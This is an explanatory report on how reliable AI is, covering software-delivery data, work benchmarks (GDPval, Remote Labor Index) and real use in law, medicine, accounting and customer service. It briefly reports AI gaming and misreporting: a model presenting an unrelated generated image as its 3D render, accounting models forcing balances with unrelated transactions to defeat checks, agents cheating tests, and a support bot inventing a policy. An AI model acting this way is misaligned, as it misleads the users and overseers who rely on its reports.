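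Google's DORA research programme studies software delivery. Google sells AI coding tools and the cloud services that run software, so it has an interest in wider AI adoption. In 2024, DORA associated each 25% increase in AI adoption with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. In its mid-2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, respondents who used more AI reported higher throughput, but their releases were still less stable, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. DORA's Nathen Harvey was not surprised that speed improved first, since teams are always under pressure to move faster. DORA changed how it measured these effects between the surveys, so the figures can't show the exact size of the improvement.

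Faros, which sells engineering analytics, reports a much sharper decline in quality. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* summarises the company's 2026 data on 22,000 developers, which link AI use to 66% more finished epics per developer, but 54% more bugs per developer and 243% more incidents per pull request. Median review time rose by 441%. The increase in epics is far above the 12% that Chen and Stratton ruled out for finished work. Teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as having newer code, so Chen and Stratton's design gives better evidence of AI's effects.

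The increase in bugs that Faros reports also depends on whether bugs are counted per developer, per pull request or per task. Bugs per developer rose 54%, but each developer merged 16% more pull requests, so bugs per pull request rose about 33% (1.54 ÷ 1.16). Developers also completed 34% more tasks, so bugs per task rose about 15%. The reported rise in incidents is harder to reconcile with these figures because it implies about four times as many incidents per developer. Some of that rise may reflect changes in how companies record incidents.

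DX, another seller of engineering analytics, studied more than 500 organisations. Reock reports in *State of AI Impact in Engineering* that the median number of pull requests per engineer, adjusted for complexity, rose by 37% over the four quarters to mid-2026, while the share of time spent on new features barely changed. In the industry benchmark DX uses, 4% of releases cause a problem that needs immediate repair. Some organisations are now as much as three percentage points above or below that.

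If a team increases its releases from 100 to 137 and the failure rate stays at 4%, failures rise from four to about five and a half. If the rate also rises to 7%, failures rise to nearly ten. Engineers surveyed by DX found code 3.8% easier to understand and modify than nine months earlier, but their confidence that a change would not break something fell by 6.1%. More than 90% of engineers now use AI, so DX no longer has enough non-users for a useful comparison.

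DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering protects a company when it adopts AI. In Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA says AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Faros found that quality deteriorated at strong organisations too. DORA relied on people's own reports and Faros on records from their tools, but neither randomly assigned AI to teams, so the question remains open.

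### Signs of recovery

CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests software automatically, has published some of the clearest evidence of improvement. At the beginning of 2026, its customers' average activity had risen by 59% in a year, but daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* reports that the gains went mostly to the top 5% of teams. Customers were also struggling with oversized changes and broken builds, and the success rate of tests on the main branch, the shared version of a program, had reached a five-year low.

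By August, success rates had recovered and developers were fixing broken main branches sooner, according to CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit. The company based this on more than 22 million automatic build and test runs. Teams were running more checks each time, so weaker testing probably doesn't explain the recovery. But these checks run before or around release, so they don't measure how often software fails for customers.

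The typical team was still not delivering faster. Since the first quarter, activity had grown by 40% on feature branches, where developers work on unfinished changes, and by 17% on the main branch. The median main branch still ran its checks about 1.7 times a day, while the top 5% had gone from 9.1 times the median to 10.4 times.

Some companies are rebuilding their release process to handle the larger volume of code changes. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company changed its testing and monitoring, automated more maintenance, and expanded its capacity to roll back faulty releases.

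## How does AI do when many occupations are given the same test?

AI now often matches professionals at producing office documents, but it fails at most freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and product design. Researchers found this by giving the same models work from many occupations. Their tests are not precise enough to rank software development against law, accounting or nursing. They also show that how long a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well within software, but poorly across different kinds of work.

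*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compared three of these tests. Scores have risen since, but the differences between the tests remain.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
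| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges the result | Human experts | Human evaluators | An AI model with a list of required facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

### GDPval

GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), is OpenAI's test of office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, they considered only occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, and chose up to five with the highest total pay. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists the resulting 44 occupations, which include software developers, lawyers, accountants, registered nurses and editors.

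Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished result. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote in Excel, using a price list and standards from the World Health Organization.

The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's result with the professional's, without labels, and decide whether one is better or they tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempts each task three times, and three graders judge each attempt. Graders could sometimes guess which result came from AI, because models have recognisable writing styles and Grok's results occasionally included its name.

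In 2025, graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 39%. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning or tying 74% of the time, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

AI work that loses to a professional's can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5 results that had lost. The experts rated nearly half as acceptable but weaker, and about 29% as unfit for use. They disagreed with the original graders on the other 23%, which they thought were better than the professional's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

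As with coding agents at OpenAI, the time saved depends partly on how long it takes to check the work. The 220 tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing an AI result took 109. Suppose a professional tries GPT-5 first, keeps its result if it is better than their own would be, and otherwise does the task by hand. GPT-5 takes about four minutes and its result is better 39% of the time, so the average is 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, the professional would lose time. If a model's result were better 60% of the time and review still took 109 minutes, the saving would be about a third.

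More recent GDPval results compare models with one another instead of with people. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from Artificial Analysis, uses Elo, the rating system used in chess. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. The margin of error is about 25 points for each rating, so the three are effectively tied. Claude Fable 5.2 was 36 points behind Opus 5.5, so on the usual Elo scale Opus 5.5 would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. These ratings can't show how far AI has moved past February's 74%, because they include no human work.

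### Software developers and other professionals

On GDPval, every model did badly in some occupations, while several models nearly matched the professionals in others. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the strongest models came close to parity in the government, retail and wholesale sectors. Those sectors include compliance officers, pharmacists and order clerks, but not developers, lawyers, accountants, nurses or editors.

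Five tasks per occupation are far too few to rank those five professions. Suppose AI can do exactly half of all legal tasks and half of all software tasks, and it always succeeds or always fails at each task. If researchers draw five tasks at random from each field, the two scores will differ by at least 40 percentage points about a third of the time. Repeated attempts and extra graders make each task's result more accurate, but they don't make five tasks representative of a profession.

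The test also covers more of some jobs than others. GDPval includes only work that people can do on a computer, so its nursing tasks involve writing documents such as care plans. A high score on those tasks would show that AI is good at nursing paperwork, but not whether it could notice that a patient has become confused or insert a drip. The test leaves out less of a developer's work, since nearly all of that work is done on a computer, but a single request can't reproduce years of maintaining the same program.

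### File formats and taste

Graders consider style, layout and appearance as well as accuracy. GPT-5 was better than Claude Opus 4.1 at following instructions and calculating correctly, but Claude was better at formatting documents and laying out slides. GPT-5 did best when the output was plain text, and Claude did best when it was a PDF, spreadsheet or presentation. An occupation's score therefore depends partly on the kinds of files its workers produce.

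Patwardhan and colleagues showed how much presentation matters by giving GPT-5 more detailed instructions. Before the change, more than half of its PDFs contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers told it to convert each document to images and inspect them before finishing. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points, even though it had learned nothing new about law or accounting. In some tests the researchers also let it choose the best of four attempts, but the five-point gain came from the better instructions alone.

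Differences in graders' taste also limit how precise the scores can be. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Picking winners by coin toss would produce 50% agreement. Experts disagree about the quality of work far more often than automatic tests give conflicting results about whether a program runs, so small differences between models on GDPval mean little.

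### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 freelance projects, most of which clients originally paid for. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought most of the projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished result. The average project took 29 hours and was worth $633, but half took 11.5 hours or less.

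Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. They allow a minor flaw in the AI's version if the professional's has a similar one. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Only 2.5% of results passed, and two people who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every result that had passed, and they found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects.

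The best agent at launch was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%. It completed some of the cheaper projects, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Some press reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the lower figure probably covers the full set. With so few projects, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

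Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5%. In the original tests, an agent using Scale AI's simulated desktop normally had one hour per project, and no agent could spend more than $30. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A separate AI critic also reviewed each result and sent it back for improvement. The difference between the results of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is stronger evidence of better models, because both used the newer set-up.

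Progress has also been uneven. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores only 1.25% on Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lower than several older systems.

### Which freelance work AI can do

The early successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the music, designed logos and advertisements, wrote reports and collected data from websites. They also wrote code for interactive charts. Agents did badly on work they had to check by looking, listening or interacting, such as architecture, games and some web development.

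Many failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of results, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some results had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next.

By July 2026 the failures were often subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude close up. Fable 5 also made smoother animations for a tree-care company and more accurate floor plans than the other models did. The Center for AI Safety still judged that a client would not accept any of the three as finished work.

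The index can't show how programming compares with other jobs, because it leaves out much of programming. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end, desktop and mobile development, mainly because evaluators could not easily judge the results in a web browser. They also excluded content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, and most legal work, because of privacy concerns. AI would probably have scored higher if the sample had included more writing and back-end programming.

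Fable 5 is no longer among the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 17.4% for Fable 5. AutomationBench tests agents in simulated business software, which is different work, but a gain this large suggests that 15.8% understates what agents can do in late 2026.

### Why an automated judge was too generous

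Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. The agent opened both results in real programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the results from four older models, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators had passed. They then used it to judge two newer models.

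| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Judging these projects requires some of the same skills as doing them. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce realistic pictures from it. It made a crude, malformed model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the model. A person can catch this by opening the 3D model and looking at it from several sides. An AI judge that can't operate the software reliably may see only the picture.

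This also suggests why adjusting the judge on older models did not work. When most results are unfinished or visibly poor, a judge can get the overall pass rate right without examining them closely. Newer models produce more results that look finished, so the judge has to find hidden faults, and its accuracy on older models' results does not show how well it can do that.

The judge was still useful for ranking the models, since its order had a correlation of 0.90 with the human order. A company could use such a judge to choose between two agents, but should not rely on it to estimate how many projects the better one will complete.

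GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. It agreed with them less often when grading OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because it is based on GPT-5 and AI models tend to rate their own output more highly. The grader also could not properly test three of the five software developer tasks, because it could run only Python and those tasks needed other languages.

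### Banking, consulting and law

APEX-Agents, made by the company Mercor, tests AI on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one task, the AI must determine whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. In another, it must build a financial model of what shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust.

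The agent has to find the relevant documents in a file system that also holds duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about other clients. This is more like ordinary office work than GDPval is, because GDPval supplies only the files a task needs. The answer is text in about 90% of tasks. An AI model checks it against a list of specific facts, which is easier than judging an animation or a floor plan.

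Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%, and current models would probably do better. Brand and Burnham also suspected that the test understated what models could do, because agents had to work with 79 special tools, many of which duplicated Python tools they could already use.

The professionals who wrote the test's tasks revised them with AI to make them harder for models, so the tasks may be harder than a typical day's work. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 30% of a lawyer's work. The test also has no software tasks, so it can't show whether law is harder for AI than programming.

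### Is longer work harder?

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, mostly on software work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated time horizons for other fields using nine existing benchmarks. Time horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which an agent looks at a screen and clicks and types like a person.

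AI was improving at visual computer use about as fast as at software work, but was roughly two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, doubling its equivalent of a time horizon about every 20 months. These estimates are all rough, because METR often had only a model's overall score and had to assume that success fell with task length as quickly as it did in software.

The gap in computer use may be out of date. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, had attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find items on a screen. It also earned 72.6% of the points on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. These results can't be converted into a time horizon, because the 40 minutes are the model's working time, not a person's,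 and the score includes credit for partly finished tasks.

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR checks this by estimating how much an agent's odds of failure rise when task length doubles. On its own software tasks, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8. METR considers the relationship too weak to use if the factor is below about 1.3. The table shows what these factors mean for an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks.

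| Task length | Success if the factor is 1.8 | Success if the factor is 1.3 | Success if length has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% | 43% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 24% | 37% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 15% | 31% | 50% |

Questions about videos show what goes wrong when the relationship is weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend suggests it would still answer half the questions correctly for videos more than 16 hours long. That doesn't mean it can do 16 hours of human work, because a question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than a question about a short one.

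The Remote Labor Index provides stronger evidence that the time a task takes people is not a universal measure of how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that AI's success rate did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. A skilled person can sometimes quickly transcribe a piece of music that current AI cannot, while AI may take a few minutes to make a digital illustration that takes a person hours.

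In GDPval, however, AI did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Both results can be true if length affects difficulty within one kind of work but explains little of the difference between kinds. Suppose AI succeeds at 40% of short illustration projects and 30% of long ones, and at 5% of short transcription projects and none of the long ones. If 80% of short projects are transcriptions and 80% of long projects are illustrations, AI will complete 12% of the short projects and 24% of the long ones. Longer projects then look easier overall, even though they are harder in both fields. GDPval's tasks are more alike, since most involve research and writing, so length may be a better guide to difficulty there.

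A modest effect of project length could be hard to detect in the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers reported their own hours, 16% of projects have no recorded time, and even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects. But the result is enough to rule out a simple conversion from the length of task AI can complete in software to the length it can complete in other fields. An agent that can complete week-long programming tasks may still fail at a drawing that takes an architect two hours.

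### Why the tests disagree

The same model can get very different results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons with experts' work on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects at a medium setting. A higher setting would probably have raised the second score, but the difference in settings is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

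The kind of work is a more likely explanation. Most GDPval tasks end in a report, a spreadsheet or a presentation, and language models learn mainly from text. The Remote Labor Index mostly asks for videos, 3D models, drawings and sound, and by design it excludes writing that AI could already do. GDPval therefore has a larger share of tasks that models are good at than the Remote Labor Index does, and neither is a representative sample of all work.

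The early set-up probably also held down scores on the Remote Labor Index. Popular design programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux computers that agents used, so agents had to use alternatives such as GIMP. The standard of success explains little of the gap, because in both tests the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good as a professional's.

In both tests, an agent receives one set of instructions and delivers one result, with no chance to ask the client a question or revise a draft after feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this problem by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Both tests also leave out teamwork and physical work.

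Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to reflect real usefulness, but more for delegating separate tasks than for replacing whole jobs. They compare this with coding agents' effect on programming, where people spend less time carrying out the work and more time planning and checking it.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. These tests are more realistic because agents have to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available points. The share of tasks they completed can differ from this figure, because a chart with one wrong label can earn most of its points and still be unpublishable.

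## How reliable is AI in other professions in practice?

Outside software, AI's record in real use is very uneven. Driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics improved clinicians' decisions but did not clearly help more patients recover. Courts around the world have found invented or misrepresented legal material in more than 2,300 cases. These results have different denominators, such as miles, patients and citations, so they are not a basis for ranking the professions.

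### Law

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors in legal briefs into five categories drawn from real filings: citing a case that doesn't exist, giving a real case the wrong name, pointing to the wrong page, altering a quotation, and citing a real case for something it doesn't support. An invented case is the easiest to catch because a search of a legal database will not find it, whereas somebody has to read a misrepresented case to catch the error.

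Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Many of the cases were not lawyers' mistakes. Of 50 cases listed for 4 to 17 November 2025, people representing themselves were responsible for 29 and lawyers for 19. The other two involved an expert witness, whose fee a German court reduced to zero, and a judge, whose order Colombia's supreme court quashed.

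The lawyer who signs a brief is supposed to check it. If they don't, the other side, the judge and the judge's clerks have to. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a family dispute over an Oregon winery in which the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented citations and eight invented quotations. One of the clients may have helped generate them, but the court found that the lawyers had done nothing to verify the citations. The ABA Journal reports that two lawyers had to pay $110,000 in fines and legal fees.

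Most penalties are much smaller. Only four of the 50 cases from November 2025 show a fine or an order to pay costs, and many ended with a warning. Lawyers can be sanctioned even when they use a specialist product. A Pennsylvania lawyer had to pay $4,000 for eight fake citations from a leading legal research tool, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). The client may not suffer. Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

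The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes this mainly to better AI, and told Robert that there are not many cases, "all things considered".

Part of this fall may disappear, because Charlotin often finds cases late. The database held about 712 cases at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By October 2026 it listed 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026 (Demir, *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). The other 939 were from earlier years, so Charlotin had added more than 200 older cases since the end of 2025.

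The errors may also be getting harder to notice. In 933 of the 2,203 cases (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. An American appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If AI invents fewer cases but still misdescribes real ones, courts will detect a smaller share of its errors.

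The database can't provide an error rate for legal AI because nobody knows how many briefs people have written with AI, and the database omits errors that no court noticed.

### Tests of legal AI

Controlled tests can measure error rates. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT, using the default free model of each period, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The test did not cover 2026 models, which Charlotin thinks are better.

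A brief is much more likely to contain a false citation than any single citation is to be false. If a brief has 20 citations and each has an independent 6.57% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9343^20, or about 74%. At 1.23% per citation, it is about 22%. Real errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would make both figures lower.

AI can help check legal briefs, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and added examples of AI misdescribing court rulings. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false. Some of its failures were due to limited access to legal databases, which is also a problem for people who can't afford a subscription.

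Commercial legal research tools search a database before answering, which reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The companies have since updated these products, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

The testing company Vals AI compared newer AI tools with lawyers in October 2025. Each answered 210 research questions, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Lawyers were accurate 71% of the time, ChatGPT 80%, and three specialist tools 79% to 81%, as LawNext reports in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, and the AI tools took seconds or minutes. Lawyers still did better on about a third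 of the question types, especially those that required distinguishing similar precedents or reconciling conflicting ones. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters chose not to take part.

AI that beats lawyers on average can still be dangerous if it gives an answer when it should report that it found nothing. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose the statement that describes what the cited court decided. In 1,670 passages, Demir removed the right statement, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six inexpensive language models chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those passages.

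Demir ran the models with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models would probably do better at full effort. More caution also has a drawback. The most cautious model in the study, which gives probabilities instead of writing text, chose wrongly in only 30% of those passages, but it also rejected 26% of the passages that did have a right answer. This may be a good trade for a lawyer, because an unnecessary rejection means an extra search, while a wrong citation can lead to a fine.

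### Medicine

In medicine, an error can mean a bad decision or a patient who does not get better. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, show how much the choice of definition matters. Most of Penda's patients are treated by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As they type their notes, a tool called AI Consult checks for mistakes using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open a red alert before continuing, but they can ignore the advice.

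One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect on any other day, and she credited the tool with helping her catch it. She sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, but independent physicians rated the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits, which implies that the physicians found such errors in about a third of visits without AI.

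In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

In a later randomized trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

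Yet experts who read the notes from 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI more highly. This may be partly because better notes can make care look better than it was. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, also says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that go away by themselves, so even much better decisions may barely change how many recover.

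Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A more accurate model would not fix this by itself, although clinicians might trust it more than GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models.

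The tool cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it appeared to save on antibiotics. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths in the trial to its advice. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harm, and the researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in these events could take more than 100,000 patients.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

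Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten, according to The New Republic.

Ten years later, radiologists are in great demand. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). US government statisticians expect their number to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

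The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's remarks, separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was partly right about the technology. By 2017 the AI model CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In 2016 there were 25 AI products for radiology on the market, and American regulators approved 253 in a single recent year, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026).

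But finding pneumonia on an X-ray is one task, and radiologists look for many conditions on many kinds of scan. Hinton's advice also depended on how many scans doctors would order, which he could not predict from his knowledge of AI. An ageing population needs more imaging, and some AI tools increase the number of images that hospitals expect radiologists to review. The number of jobs for radiologists can therefore grow even if AI reads some scans very well. To test Hinton's claim about diagnosis, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of AI and radiologists on the full range of a hospital's scans.

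### Accounting

Small bookkeeping errors can grow because each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances. Suppose a company pays $3,000 a month on a loan, of which $1,000 is interest and $2,000 reduces the debt, but an AI records each payment entirely as interest. The accounts would overstate the debt by $2,000 after one month and $24,000 after a year. Comparing the accounts with the lender's statement would reveal the error, but comparing them with the bank statement wouldn't, because the total paid each month is correct.

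In *Can LLMs Do Accounting?*, the accounting software company Penrose (2025) gave AI models a real software company's financial records and asked them to close the books, which means completing and checking the accounts, for each month of a year. It then compared their balances with a professional accountant's. The best models, from Anthropic and xAI, were more than 95% accurate in the first months, but their balances were more than 15% off by the end of the year. Some other models stopped without completing a single month.

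When the accounts did not match the bank's records, the models sometimes used unrelated transactions to make the totals agree, which defeated the checks meant to catch their mistakes. Some coding agents similarly cheat to pass tests, but the accounting version may be harder to discover because the accounts then look complete. Penrose sells accounting automation, and it tested models from mid-2025 on one company's books, so its figures are a poor guide to how accurate today's models are. The way the errors accumulated is more likely to apply elsewhere.

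AI seems to work better in accounting when an accountant stays in charge. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie (2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized companies. Accountants who used AI finished monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to other work. The study did not randomly assign accountants to use AI, so some of the difference may be because those who used it were already better organised.

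An accountant can usually fix an error with a correcting entry. The error costs more if the company has already paid the wrong tax, or if a bank has lent it money based on the accounts.

### Customer service

A support agent can fail by leaving a customer's problem unsolved or by giving a wrong answer. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), studied an AI tool that suggested replies to 5,172 support agents at a large software company. The company introduced the tool in stages, which allowed a staggered comparison like Chen and Stratton's. Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

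The company introduced the tool in 2020 and 2021, so the study covers an early generation of AI. People also read each suggestion before using it, so the study can't show what happens when AI talks to customers without human review.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. It was still using the assistant late that year, when it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents. Klarna appears to have found that AI could handle most conversations, but that some customers still needed a person.

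Klarna reports its own figures, and such figures depend on what counts as a solved problem. If a customer gives up and closes the chat, the company may record a success. The share of customers who come back with the same question is a better measure, but it misses those who switch to another company.

A wrong answer can affect many customers before the company notices. In April 2025, an AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor told users that a new policy limited them to one device. No such policy existed, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions before the company corrected the mistake.

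The company usually has to pay for such errors. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his trip, which the airline's rules didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

### Driving

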